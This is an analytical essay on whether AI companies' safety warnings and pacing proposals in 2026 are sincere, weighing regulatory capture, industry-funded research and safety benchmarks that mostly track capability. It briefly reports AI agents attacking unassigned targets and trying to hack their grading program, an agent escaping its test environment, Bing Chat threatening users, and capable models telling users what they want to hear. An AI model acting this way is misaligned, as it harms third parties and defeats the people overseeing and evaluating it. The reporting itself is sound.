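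Dario Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. His second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly behaved, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

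He had rejected a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers could not have used the time. Learning about dangerous AI from the models of that period, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he argued, are worth studying, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe without halting training. He proposed putting outside evaluators in every company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

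On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The speed limit, the most specific of the five, would bar a company from using a significantly better model to improve the next one for 60 to 90 days after training it, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

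Amodei also announced voluntary steps by Anthropic. The company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants a law to require.

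### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control over the future.

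They suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in a passage the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the word that actually follows:

*loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next word)*

*perplexity = e^loss*

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 8 has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. If more training raises the probability to 1 in 4, the loss falls to 1.39 and the perplexity to 4.

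Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this measure a week earlier and published the company's own scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Publishing them therefore had a real downside for OpenAI, though a curve that shows rapid progress may also please investors.

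Anthropic replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's scores in return and offered to collaborate, but gave three reasons why the measure would make a poor limit on its own. First, it misses much of what makes a model capable, because perplexity reflects only the initial stage of training. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Second, companies could easily game the measure. Third, a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, because a company at the limit could keep improving its model that way without changing its score.

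Kaplan's objections are substantive and would apply whichever company had proposed the measure. They also leave the two companies without an agreed limit. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. DuPont's 1975 promise about CFCs had similar gaps.

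### Executives who see less danger

AI industry leaders disagree about the risks and about whether to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft quickly backed Amodei's September proposal. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed slowing down two days before the proposal appeared. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work that helped create modern AI, also says he is not worried about catastrophe.

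Both men have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips used to train models, and LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. But an honest sceptic in either position would say the same things, so their interests are a reason to check their arguments, not to dismiss them. Calling their scepticism manufactured doubt would require evidence that they privately expect the harm they play down, such as the memos Alan Rodgman wrote at R. J. Reynolds. Observers should also ask executives who issue warnings for evidence of what they privately believe, since false warnings can be as profitable as false reassurance.

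### Do the warnings sell the product?

Critics' first suspicion is that the warnings are advertising, since an AI that could overpower humanity could presumably also do business tasks such as accounting. The claim is easy to make, nobody can check it yet, and it presents the speaker as one of the few people who understand the most important technology in history. Quartz observed that an earlier essay by Amodei, in which he imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", also read as a "positioning statement".

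The suspicion explains some warnings better than others. A company that wanted to impress customers would describe a powerful and obedient product. Amodei described agents that attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the program grading their work, which should worry a business considering running agents on its own computers. The agents in his main example did belong to OpenAI, and a company known for caution can gain when people fear its rival's product. But he added that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents, and that it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure.

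### Do they draw attention away from present harm?

A company's warning about AI can distract from other harms even if the danger is real. Legislators and reporters have limited time, and a company accused of harming its users today would rather discuss what AI might do to humanity later. The tobacco industry's research committee did something similar when it funded good studies of the origins of cancer but avoided studying cigarettes.

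If the warnings were meant to distract the authorities in 2026, they did not work well. Eight states sued OpenAI over harm to users a month after Amodei's first essay, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies under consumer protection law. There might have been more scrutiny without the warnings, but that can't be tested. The distant and present dangers have also begun to overlap, since the break-in at Hugging Face was both a crime against a company and Amodei's evidence of worse to come.

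After Congress required warning labels on cigarette packets, cigarette makers could tell juries that smokers had known the risk. An AI company might hope to use its own warnings in the same way. Amodei has argued against his company's interest on this point. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that obeying AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability" and that new rules should leave existing liability law as strong as it is. This would also benefit people harmed by today's products.

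### Would the rules shut out rivals?

The third suspicion is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Safety rules often have fixed costs. Suppose resident evaluators and the related paperwork cost $20 million a year. That would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 20% for one that takes in $100 million.

A strict waiting period would be harder on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Any laboratory can use such a model for AI research as soon as its weights are public, so the rule would effectively ban developers from publishing a frontier model's weights until the period ended. Shared limits could also preserve the companies' current ranking. A pause in 2023 would have kept Anthropic behind OpenAI, whereas one in 2026 would keep it near the front. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety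 work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed critics' objections to the July statement, including that it was regulatory capture, that it was naive about China, and that it asked Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. The support of rival chief executives does not rule out capture, because leading companies might agree on limits out of shared fear or because the limits would protect all of them from newcomers.

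The companies' policy requests are more informative. Lawfare noted that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Governance of superintelligence* likewise warned against applying strict standards to technology far below the level that concerned the company. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which would expose Anthropic to more rules than a single national standard would.

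These positions make regulatory capture an unlikely explanation if the supposed victims are small firms. They do less to rule it out if the victims are companies just behind the leaders, including the Chinese developers of the best open models. Amodei supports tighter controls on exports to China. His national security reasons may well be sincere, but the controls also hold back competitors. Even a self-interested motive would not make the rules bad. DuPont's support for a treaty on CFCs served its own interests and also helped protect the ozone layer.

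### Alexander's reply

In October 2026, the writer Scott Alexander called all three suspicions "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* and gave three arguments, some stronger than others.

Some experts who warn about AI have no company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences, most of them academics, more than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or higher. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, turned to campaigning the same year. Others risked or gave up money to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving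 up millions.

This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the concern. It is weaker evidence of why they publicise it, because a company can exploit a real danger. Outsiders can also become insiders again. Alexander lists Paul Christiano among those who left OpenAI, but Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation a few weeks before Alexander's article appeared.

Alexander's second argument is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei debated the risk of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. Anthropic did not exist yet, so he could not have been planning to promote it.

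The argument fits some leaders better than others, because a long record of concern counts in favour of the person who has it, not the whole industry. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of a 2017 presentation at OpenAI, in which Page Hedley, a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired, suggested a coalition of laboratories to avoid a catastrophic race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking "how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Nine years later, Brockman endorsed a proposal for shared limits. He may have changed his mind as the technology improved, and one man's memory of a meeting is weak evidence.

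Alexander's last argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Frightening the public is risky for a company. Parekh recalls that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's as well. A company that only wanted publicity could find a safer way to get it. Still, this is the weakest of the three arguments, because companies do adopt foolish strategies and the warnings may be less risky than they look.

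Together, the replies show that the companies did not make up the danger, and they make it likely that Amodei in particular believes what he says. They do not show whether his company acts on that belief.

### Sincere warnings and unchanged plans

A person can believe that the AI race is dangerous and still take part in it. Amodei acknowledges this tension. He argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In his second essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. The employees who signed the July statement gave a similar reason for not slowing down alone, namely that every company and country is under pressure from the others.

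If everyone reasons this way, sincere people will build the thing they warn about. The reasoning is also convenient for anyone who would rather not stop, and outsiders can't tell from an essay how far that convenience explains why someone accepts it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said of an earlier Anthropic proposal for a worldwide slowdown, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*). He thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Mowshowitz, who shares Amodei's fears, wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes does not.

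Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". George Weissman of Philip Morris said much the same about cigarettes in 1954, and neither man said what evidence would persuade him. Anthropic is more open than Philip Morris was, since it publishes reports on the risks of its models and has let evaluators inside. But the company would still decide for itself whether its beliefs had changed, and in February 2026 it dropped a more definite promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready.

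### What the training delay cost

A company's actions are a better guide than its warnings if it has to give something up to take them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph in which Amodei explained why Anthropic delayed training its next model. Anthropic had decided that the model needed better alignment and security for its weights, so it moved the start of training from November to January. He said that no accident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

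Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that models the pace of AI progress, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). They thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the company can use what it has learned when training starts.

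The waiting periods would have a larger effect if companies kept to them for every new model. Lifland estimated their effect on two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate how long they would delay superintelligence.

| Length of wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
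|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even a 60-day wait would therefore gain about a third of a year, while Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two". These estimates are medians from a single model of a process nobody has observed, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. They would have to be too low by a factor of about three for the wait to gain even one year.

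Häggström (2026) was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. After the first essay, he had compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After the second, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

However, only the delay's cost to Anthropic, not its benefit to the public, helps show whether the company is sincere. A delay that barely affects when dangerous AI arrives could still lose Anthropic customers to a rival whose model comes out six weeks sooner. But continuing research during the delay reduces this cost too. Outsiders also can't easily distinguish a delay for safety from one caused by late chips or unfinished software, so a company whose schedule had slipped anyway could say it was delaying for safety. The METR staff working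 inside Anthropic are well placed to check the real reason.

Other steps may have been bigger sacrifices. Holding back new models from general release gives up revenue. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work, which slows the research that continues during a training delay. If that reassignment continues into 2027, it would be better evidence than the six-week delay.

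OpenAI has paused too. Altman and Brockman wrote that in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. A company whose agents escape has practical and legal reasons to stop whatever it believes about superintelligence, so by the odds rule this pause is weaker evidence of what it believes than one that no accident forced. After an earlier temporary slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

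### Warnings and share prices

Both companies issued their warnings when they had shares to sell. Amodei published his first essay in September, about ten weeks before Anthropic's stock market debut, and commentators were already asking how Altman's support for pacing would affect an OpenAI offering. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that staff could sell 10% of their shares that day.

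An employee's resignation over safety may also have prompted the September essay. *The New York Times*, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), noted that the essay appeared days after the resignation. But Anthropic had already said on its blog, in a passage Fortune quoted on 2 September, that it would say more about pacing "in the coming weeks", so it was planning some kind of statement before the resignation made news.

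A call for slower progress would be an odd way to prepare for a share sale. Investors in AI companies are mostly paying for future growth, and Amodei was asking governments to restrain it. He could have kept quiet until December. But the essay may have helped the sale if investors took it as proof of how valuable the technology was about to become.

The training delay became public eleven days after the debut, so it could not have influenced the price at which Anthropic sold its shares. Amodei wrote only that the company had decided on it "recently". If the decision was made before 19 November, people buying shares that day would have wanted to know about it.

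Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the second essay. They had dipped below their $83 offer price a week earlier. One morning's trading can't show what caused the rise, and Anthropic could not have been sure of it beforehand. But the rise suggests that shareholders did not expect the delay to cost them much, which weakens the case for treating it as a costly signal.

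### What the companies' own staff say

Some employees describe the danger more starkly than their chief executives do. According to Axios, Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed the July statement, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Another signatory wrote in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* that the leading laboratories were "very close to AI that can exceed even the best people" on almost every measure of intelligence. Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it was "gambling with our lives", according to Alexander.

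Anthropic said in the blog post that Fortune quoted that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed the July statement. The AI Daily Brief lists Amodei among the signatories. Cigarette makers, by contrast, kept their scientists' warnings from the public.

These comments may be unrepresentative, because people with grave doubts are more likely than contented colleagues to speak out or resign. The signatories also asked only for the tools to slow down, so signing does not show that someone wants training to stop.

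Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Gao could agree if those choices include slowing down, but Coxon evidently thought Anthropic was making the wrong ones. Internal test results would show which view the evidence supports and whether executives had seen that evidence when they wrote.

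## Studies that look for these patterns in AI companies

Few internal documents from AI companies are public, so researchers who suspect these companies of repeating the behavior of tobacco and oil companies have worked from news reports, funding records, test scores and public statements. These sources can show what a company did, but rarely what it believed at the time.

### A checklist drawn from guilty industries

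Goldberg and Vandenberg compiled the most detailed general checklist of ways to manufacture doubt. They studied the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank whose scientists played down global warming. They found 28 deceptive tactics in books, journal articles, journalism and legal evidence about these cases. Five of the tactics appeared in all five cases.

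| Tactic found in all five cases | Honest conduct that can look similar |
|---|---|
| Attacking the design of unwelcome studies | Pointing out a real flaw |
| Recruiting reputable people to defend the industry's position | Asking qualified experts for their opinion |
| Misrepresenting data | Making a mistake, or choosing a measure that later proves misleading |
| Using exaggerated or absolute language, such as "junk science" | Overstating a case that is basically right |
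| Influencing government agencies and laws | Lobbying openly under the company's own name |

Goldberg and Vandenberg consider these five the strongest signs of manufactured doubt and expect them to appear in new cases. But they studied only known offenders, so they could not tell how often honest companies use the same tactics. Nearly every large company lobbies and hires experts, so by the odds rule those two tactics are probably very weak evidence of manufactured doubt.

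Hiding incriminating information is likely to be much more revealing, because honest companies have less to hide. It is not among the five because Goldberg and Vandenberg found it in only four of the cases, but they say it should count for more than tactics like hosting a one-sided conference, which people with good evidence also do.

Accusing a company of some of the 28 tactics, such as "misrepresenting data" or "inappropriately questioning causality", also requires first deciding that the company is wrong about the evidence. When Anthropic criticised OpenAI's proposed measure of AI progress, for example, a hostile reader could have called it an attack on study design, but only someone who understood the measure could tell whether the objections were sound. Goldberg and Vandenberg accept that using their list takes expert judgement. They also warn that a tactic may seem absent only because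 the documents are missing, which is a serious problem when studying AI companies.

### Counting tactics in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, drew up a similar list for AI. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation, and the team combined their notes with earlier research on other industries. They identified 27 mechanisms companies can use to bend rules and public debate in their favour, including lobbying, bribery, retaliation against whistleblowers, and hyping technology. They searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and counted 249 instances.

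The total mixes two different sets of articles. Seventy-five were Reuters reports from around the time of the first global AI summit, in Britain, the later summits in Seoul and Paris, and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The other 25 came from the researchers' own collection of articles that showed capture, so finding it there was to be expected. The Reuters articles are better evidence, and 64 of the 75 contained at least one mechanism.

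Some mechanisms were far more common in the researchers' own collection than in the Reuters articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Companies do much of their lobbying out of reporters' sight, so the low Reuters figure doesn't show that lobbying is rare.

The Reuters counts also depend on the team's search, which kept only articles with certain words in their headlines, including "antitrust" and the names of several technology companies. This probably favoured stories about legal disputes, which may help explain why evading the law was one of the most common categories. Many of those cases concerned competition, privacy, copyright or labour law and had little to do with whether a company's safety claims were true.

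Two researchers labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and on none for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion. Some disagreement is natural with 27 mechanisms to choose from, but another team could easily have reached a different total.

The labels also cover conduct that may be honest. "Playing victim", for instance, means complaining in public about unfair rules, and some rules are unfair. The team found an argument it classed as a justification for capture in 49 of the articles, most often that regulation stifles innovation. A company might say this because it is true of a particular rule, because the company wrongly believes it, or because saying it is convenient, and a short news report seldom contains enough information to tell which.

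Birhane and colleagues describe their work as interpretive and say it does not measure how much capture occurs. As an interpretive study, it is a useful catalogue, particularly of cases in which officials repeat an industry's arguments as their own. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes well beyond what the counts support.

### Who pays for academic research on AI

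Cigarette makers also gained influence by paying university scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) asked in *The Grey Hoodie Project* whether technology companies could be doing the same. The title refers to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no known tobacco links who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke.

"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and checked whether they had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. It also looked for looser ties, such as an internship or a company scholarship in graduate school.

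| Professors whose ties could be established | Direct funding from a large technology company | Any financial tie during their career |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Artificial intelligence | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one recent paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The percentages leave out professors who did not publish enough about their funding, including 118 in the count of direct funding. The overall share would be 29% if none of those 118 had taken company money and 73% if all of them had.

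Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than other AI professors, so the figures give no sign that companies singled out the people most likely to criticise them. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that companies did this. They point out that historians know why tobacco companies funded research only because lawsuits exposed the companies' files, and nobody has comparable files from technology companies.

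They also did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors, which would be a more direct test of influence. They worry mainly that money steers researchers towards some questions and away from others, as the tobacco industry's grants did, even if nobody intends it. In AI, for example, mathematical work on fairness might get funding while research on whether a police force should use facial recognition at all gets none.

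*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) analyzed about 49,800 papers and found that large technology companies were funding a shrinking share of the work at the top AI conferences. But researchers were increasingly citing that work, while industry-funded papers cited relatively little work from outside industry. Researchers may be citing industry-funded work more because of undue influence, or because companies can afford experiments that universities can't.

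Readers often don't know when research has industry funding. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the papers it examined had ties to industry, but only one in five disclosed any. The rates may differ for AI research, but the finding is a good reason to check an author's career as well as the disclosure at the end of a paper.

Researchers disagree about how to limit industry influence. Abdalla and Abdalla favour cutting most financial relationships between companies and academics, because disclosure reveals a conflict of interest without removing it. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, reject an absolute firewall. They call for stricter disclosure and want reporters to routinely ask scientists about industry money. A firewall would hinder outside research on AI, because researchers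 often need a company's cooperation to study its systems.

### Does asking for more evidence delay action?

Cigarette makers and oil companies often said that governments should wait for better science. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that even sincere calls for "evidence-based" AI rules can delay regulation in the same way.

One study illustrates the resemblance by having readers match three anonymous quotations to the debates they came from. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The physicist Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The third quotation comes from members of Congress who opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The three are hard to tell apart, but this is only limited evidence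 that the bill's opponents were dishonest or wrong, because honest people also ask for evidence, and sometimes the feared danger never arrives.

Their argument is stronger on why the existing evidence may be lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure in a laboratory than about slow effects on society. A good record can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful missions made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings before the 1986 launch that destroyed it.

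Companies may even have a legal reason not to collect evidence. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide warning businesses that if an engineer describes a possible defect in an email, an opposing lawyer may later show it to a jury. Without a rule that makes companies record dangers, careful companies create evidence against themselves that careless ones avoid creating.

People with differing interests have made the opposing case. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that helps fund Leading the Future, argued that governments should wait until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to that of existing software. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a related argument in their book *AI Snake Oil*. They wrote that nobody can usefully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because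 "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". This is a fair objection to any rule that depends on such an estimate.

Weak evidence can produce bad rules. Many proposals cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which is a poor guide to danger. A ban based on it could stop a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one, and politicians may be slow to repeal a mistaken law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, also argues that legislators who rush to protect the public may leave it exposed to regulatory capture, especially in a fast-moving field where a few companies know much more than the government.

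Casper and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what companies may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report accidents. Scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 process measures, none of which requires knowing which dangers are real.

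They probably understate the burden of reporting rules on companies. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, which is more plausible for Google than for a company with ten employees. They also answer the fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter laws by saying this would happen only if the reports persuaded legislators. That is a good answer for the public, though a company might still reasonably dislike it.

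The distinction narrows the dispute. In his 2024 veto of SB 1047, Governor Newsom said that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, whose disclosure and reporting requirements are process rules. When a company says the evidence is too thin, observers can therefore check whether it supports rules that would produce more. By the odds rule, they have much more reason to suspect a company that calls for evidence but fights reporting requirements than one that opposes only a ban.

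Casper and colleagues also point to a conflict of interest. In 2024, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching rules. Five of the seventeen, including a vice-president at Meta and the co-founders of several AI businesses, had company ties that the article did not list. The article later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them.

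The omission was a fault, but it doesn't settle whether the argument was right. Two of the five later worked on the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Fei-Fei Li co-led and Percy Liang advised on. It recommended more disclosure by AI companies and more testing by outsiders. Those recommendations would be odd if business ties had decided their views.

### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

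AI companies often support safety claims with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A company can mislead with an accurate score if the benchmark measures something other than safety, as cigarette makers did with tar figures from smoking machines. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks mainly measure how capable a model is.

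They first gave each of 26 chat models a single ability score, based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score was the weighted mix of test results on which the models differed most, and it captured about 71% of the variation among them.

They then ranked the models by ability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed:

*rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))*

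Here *n* is the number of models. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose two lists rank five models in the same order, except that the fourth and fifth are swapped. Those two models are each off by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9.

TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions designed to tempt a model into repeating popular misconceptions. Researchers often use it to measure truthfulness, but models' scores on it had a 0.81 correlation with their ability. That is about as high as the correlation between the math sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, which are meant to test the same skill. A company could train a bigger model without doing any safety work and advertise the resulting rise in its TruthfulQA score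 as progress on honesty, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
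| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy test | It does not just repeat the answer the user wants | −0.67 |

The last two rows show the opposite trend. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so a better sycophancy score in a more capable model would be stronger evidence of deliberate safety work than a higher TruthfulQA score.

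A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit, whatever caused the improvement. The correlation counts against the narrower claim that the company did something for safety beyond making its model more capable. Companies can also misuse benchmarks without meaning to deceive. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind mistakenly used one ability-related test as a safety measure, although the test's makers had included it only as a comparison.

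They recommended that new safety benchmarks report how strongly they correlate with ability. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers over long tasks, does so and finds that more capable models are generally safer on it, though not reliably safe.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They found that how strongly a safety score correlates with general capability can depend on how one calculates the score. On R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The R-Judge score had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge when it gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when it counted just how often the model recognised a safe record.

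R-Judge's usual headline score has a stranger weakness. It is an F1 score, which rewards a model for catching unsafe records and penalises false alarms, but gives no direct credit for correctly calling a record safe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time, without reading anything, would get:

*F1 = 2 × share of unsafe records ÷ (1 + share of unsafe records)*

With 52.7% of the records unsafe, that comes to 0.69, which beat five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues scored.

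A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Of 18 models, the one rated safest on AgentHarm was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that correctly recognised only 4% of the safe records on R-Judge. LPS-Bench avoids this problem by excluding failed runs.

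The benchmarks ranked the same 18 models in quite different orders, which is reasonable because they test different behaviour, but a company can choose to cite only the one on which its model does best. Small samples can also mislead. Among the first seven models Wang and colleagues tested, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognising safe records, with a correlation of −0.64, but this pattern disappeared in the sample of 18.

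In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) describe a limit of safety benchmarks that better scoring can't remove. A newer model may refuse more dangerous requests than an older one and still be more dangerous, because the older one wasn't capable of helping to design a weapon. A rising safety score therefore doesn't show that a company's products are becoming less dangerous.

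### How well tobacco and oil fit AI

In the *California Report*, Bommasani and colleagues used tobacco and oil more narrowly than many critics do, to find moments when better rules could have changed what happened. One was the 1960s, when cigarette makers pushed for a single mild line of warning on packets and fought a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. The report concluded that governments should require companies to disclose what they know about risks and have independent people check it. It also included pesticides, building codes and seat belts, where safety rules worked without ruining the industry.

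Bommasani and colleagues caution that AI companies may have different motives from cigarette makers, partly because many AI companies have asked for transparency and published safety frameworks, which cigarette makers never did. They add that it is too early to know whether real accountability will follow.

They are less careful with the history of oil. They call the energy companies' internal evidence "conclusive" and say Exxon's researchers predicted warming with "63%-83% accuracy". But Exxon's own staff wrote in 1982 that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet, and the percentages are the share of the company's projections that proved consistent with later temperatures. Readers who believe the oil companies were certain may excuse an AI company whose internal evidence is merely worrying, even though that is closer to what Exxon's managers had.

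The evidence of harm is less settled for AI than it was for smoking by 1964, at least for the largest dangers. Agents have already broken into other organisations' computers, and a company that denied this would be wrong, but a catastrophe caused by AI is still a forecast. The nearest parallel is the ozone layer in 1975, when chemists had a plausible mechanism and predicted ozone loss but nobody had measured any. Someone who doubts the forecast about AI is therefore not necessarily manufacturing doubt.

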